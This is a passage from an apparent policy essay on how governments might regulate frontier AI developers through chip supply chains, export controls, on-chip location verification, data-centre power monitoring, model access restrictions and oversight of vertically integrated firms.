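| Supplier | Government with direct authority | What the supplier knows about the end use |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC (manufacturing and packaging) | Taiwan | Who ordered the chips, and how many |
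| SK Hynix and Samsung (HBM) | South Korea | Which company bought the memory |
| Micron (HBM) | United States | Which company bought the memory |
| ASML (lithography machines) | Netherlands | Which factory has the machine |
| Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon (chipmaking machines) | Japan | Which factory has the machine |
| Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA (chipmaking machines) | United States | Which factory has the machine |

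Suppliers further from the developer know less about it. ASML can refuse to supply a Chinese factory, but it doesn't know which of TSMC's chips will train a frontier model. Upstream controls therefore suit a government that wants to hold back a whole country, but they are much less useful for making one developer test its models properly.

Washington also claims authority over foreign products made with American technology, under its foreign direct product rule. In 2020 it used the rule to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei. Almost every advanced chip factory uses American machines, so in principle the rule covers every foundry and memory maker in the table. Without it, the United States would have authority over only one of the three HBM makers, Micron, which has about a fifth of the market.

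Enforcing such a rule against an unwilling ally would also hurt chipmakers in the US and Taiwan. ASML makes its EUV light sources in San Diego, so the US government could in principle stop it building EUV machines for anyone, but then TSMC and Intel couldn't get them. In practice, Washington negotiates with its allies. It restricted exports of chipmaking machines to China in October 2022, but the matching Japanese and Dutch controls didn't take effect until July and September 2023. Chinese factories kept buying in the meantime, and China's share of ASML's revenue rose from about 14 per cent in 2022 to more than a quarter in 2023.

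The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to align their controls with American ones, about half as long as they took last time. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that negotiators have softened the bill. The earlier text banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, whereas the current one would allow it with American permission. ASML expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, which gives the Dutch government a reason to resist anything stricter. Brackett also warns that controls could alienate the allies whose parallel restrictions they depend on.

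The bill is one of three that congressional leaders plan to attach to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported the plan in July. Tim Scott, the last senator whose approval the plan needed, endorsed it on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) and Faisal. None of the three bills was law at that point.

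Even a complete ban on selling new chipmaking machines to China would work slowly, because the old ones would keep running, and it would give China another reason to build its own. Taiwan has cooperated with controls aimed at China's military, which also threatens Taiwan. It might be far less willing to have TSMC turn away one of its largest customers to discipline an American developer in a dispute about safety testing.

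### Safeguards inside the chips

Controls on sales end when the chip leaves the seller, but a safeguard in the chip could keep working afterwards. The most developed proposal is to verify where the chip is. A computer at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay limits how far away it can be. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

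maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2

A chip that responds to a computer within 10 milliseconds is no more than 1,000 kilometres from it. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would take at least 45 milliseconds to respond to a computer in Singapore, or 30 if the signal travelled at the full speed of light. A smuggler can't make the response arrive sooner, only delay it.

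The method is less reliable near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, and ordinary network delays could hide a move that short. A smuggler who extracted the secret key could also have another device answer from the approved place. If a chip stops answering, officials learn that something is wrong but not where the chip went. The chip also keeps working unless someone has built in a way to disable it.

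The Chip Security Act, another of the three bills, would require a check of this general kind on advanced chips sent abroad. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement. The department could choose among several mechanisms, including signals from the chips and "periodic" inspections. Rehman, who says she has no legal training, argues that inspections should instead be random or at very short notice.

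Her objection seems right, and random inspections could require little work. If 5 per cent of the chips at a site are missing, an inspector who asks to see 60 serial numbers at random has a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one missing chip (1 − 0.95⁶⁰), whether the site has 10,000 chips or 100,000. But with a month's warning, the owner could prepare fake chips and paperwork.

The chip industry is divided over whether tracking is feasible. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Representative Bill Foster, Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him it could meet them. Nvidia put nothing in writing, but it has since announced that smaller cloud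 companies outside the United States must install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits. This makes the association's doubts less credible, at least for the simpler forms of tracking.

A company that buys Nvidia's chips can't easily make them report a false location, because Nvidia controls the cryptographic keys needed to approve new firmware, the chip's built-in software. A developer that designs its own chips controls those keys itself, so it would install the location safeguard, run it and report the results.

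This matters little for tracking location, because the bill covers only chips sent abroad and officials can find a data centre in Texas without a signal from its chips. It would matter a lot if governments wanted chips to report what they were computing, because a developer could then approve firmware that understated its training runs. An independent laboratory could hold the keys and check the design before it is sent for manufacturing. But it would have to check the final version of a chip with tens of billions of transistors, which engineers using AI can keep changing until very late. A small security chip from another company would be easier to check, though it would still rely on measurements from circuits the developer had designed.

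### Data centres are hard to hide

A developer that owns its entire supply chain still needs a place to run its chips. A site with 100,000 H100s draws about 125 megawatts and needs land, cooling equipment, building permits and usually a new grid connection. Epoch AI, which has no legal powers, already tracks the largest American sites using satellite images and permits. Officials could also require utilities to report every very large customer.

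On-site generation would leave such a register incomplete. Developers have good reason to build their own power plants, since a grid connection can take years, and the utility may then have little to report. But power plants are hard to hide too. In Memphis, xAI powered its Colossus data centre partly with gas turbines. The city's mayor said only 15 were in use. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, took thermal images from the air and found 33 giving off heat. That July the county issued a permit for 15 turbines.

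Outsiders can use the pictures to estimate how much power a site generates, even when local officials have the wrong number. The pictures also show that a permit system can miss more than half of the turbines at one of the world's best-known AI sites. A regulator would need its own pictures or the right to visit. Fuel records would also help, because a large gas plant needs a pipeline.

Congress has paid more attention to how data centres affect household energy costs. Senate Democrats blocked a House-passed bill on the subject because they thought it was too weak, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*.

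Developers can spread a training run over several sites, as Google did for its first Gemini models, so a regulator has to add up the power used at all of a company's sites. More efficient algorithms are a more serious problem. A 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations draws about 48 megawatts today, but if algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, training an equally capable model would take only about half a megawatt after 2.6 years, no more than an ordinary large building uses. Officials will probably always be able to find the largest developers by their power use, but a site that can only reproduce an older frontier model will look like thousands of others.

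### Strong models as a new chokepoint

Companies that use AI to build what they once bought need access to a good enough model. OpenAI had its own when it designed Jalapeño, but most companies would have to rent one, so the strongest models could become a chokepoint too.

American developers already limit access by region. OpenAI blocked Chinese users from its programming interface in 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in China or another region it doesn't serve, even if they operate elsewhere. The developers set these rules themselves, and a determined customer can evade them. Someone secretly doing a job like GitHub's $120,000 Copilot rewrite could split it across 100 accounts, each spending $1,200, an unremarkable amount for a business customer. The networks of fraudulent accounts that Anthropic says Chinese developers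 used for distillation were far larger.

China may use its own models in the same way. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne, the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. That distinction makes sense for a government that wants leverage. A Chinese company can cut off a foreign customer that uses its model over the internet, but may be unable to recover a copy running in the customer's own data centre.

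Although open weights are the hardest copies to recover, the draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simplified licensing for open-source releases. For now, Beijing seems to care more about spreading Chinese models than about withholding them. According to Brackett, downloads of Chinese models from Hugging Face overtook those of American ones in 2025, and American companies including Airbnb and Pinterest have built Chinese open models into their products. But even simplified licensing lets officials refuse a release. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, which ChinaTalk published in October, reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

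Withholding AI models gives leverage only over tasks that open models can't yet do. Kimi K3 has already designed a prototype chip with free tools and is close to the best American models at coding, so little leverage remains over ordinary software and simple chips. A harder task, such as writing leading-edge chip design software, might need a model that only American companies have. Open models are about half a year behind, so a Chinese team planning a three-year project to write that software would then start roughly six months late. That delay would help Washington in a race, but it wouldn't keep the team dependent on American suppliers.

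This situation would change if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best weights, either on Beijing's orders or to earn more revenue. K3 would remain available permanently, but the gap between it and the best closed models would grow every month. Access to frontier models could then become a strong chokepoint within a year or two, with Washington and Beijing each controlling some of the suppliers.

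Other governments would be customers of the companies that develop frontier AI. A Council of the EU document acknowledges that companies develop frontier capabilities mainly outside the Union. Anthropic has offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model, as Pisonero Hernández reports, but the company can withdraw that offer. The AI Act lets the Commission demand access to evaluate a model, but evaluating a model is different from using it to defend European networks.

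### Bargaining with an integrated firm

If one company designed its own chips, ran its own data centres and power plants, and trained its own models, a regulator's job would be easier in one way. Officials would have a single company to inspect and hold responsible, and it couldn't blame a supplier. A duty on that company would cover the whole chain, whereas today a rule about training might need separate provisions for the cloud provider, the chip seller and the developer. The EU's right to inspect hosting infrastructure as well as weights already suits such a firm.

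However, officials would lose the kind of cross-check that exposed Megaspeed's missing chips, because a company that makes, ships and runs its own chips may leave no second set of records.

American regulators met this problem with the telephone company AT&T, which bought most of its equipment from its own subsidiary, Western Electric. They based telephone charges on AT&T's costs but had no good market price to check Western Electric's prices against. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate the two companies. The Defense Department, which relied on Western Electric for military work, opposed a break-up, and the 1956 settlement left them together. The local telephone companies did not become independent of AT&T until 1984. AT&T was highly visible and regulators controlled its prices for decades, but they struggled to verify its costs, and the military's dependence on Western Electric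 helped AT&T keep it.

Separate firms also lobby against one another. In 2025 Nvidia opposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon and Microsoft, which buy Nvidia's chips, supported it. Nvidia won that year. According to Faisal, Senator Jim Banks later told Jensen Huang that the company had spent $5 million lobbying against the bill. Still, legislators heard from well-informed companies on both sides. When one firm both makes and uses the chips, it settles such disagreements privately and lobbies for a single position.

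An integrated firm's bargaining power also falls once it has built. Before then, it can have several governments compete for its data centres by offering low taxes or light regulation. After it has spent tens of billions of dollars on buildings and power plants, it can't move them, and the government can ask for more. This is a case of the hold-up problem that Williamson described. A sensible firm would expect this and ask for guarantees before it starts. A government that grants them to win the investment may give up much of its leverage for as long as the site operates.

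The country that hosts the firm therefore stands to gain the most from integration, provided that it has the legal powers, keeps its conditions in place and doesn't rely too heavily on the firm's models for its own defence. A country that is only a customer loses more, because it can no longer influence the firm through an independent chipmaker or cloud provider and can only threaten to close its market. That threat is weaker against a firm that earns most of its money elsewhere, or that gains more from using its best model privately than from selling it.
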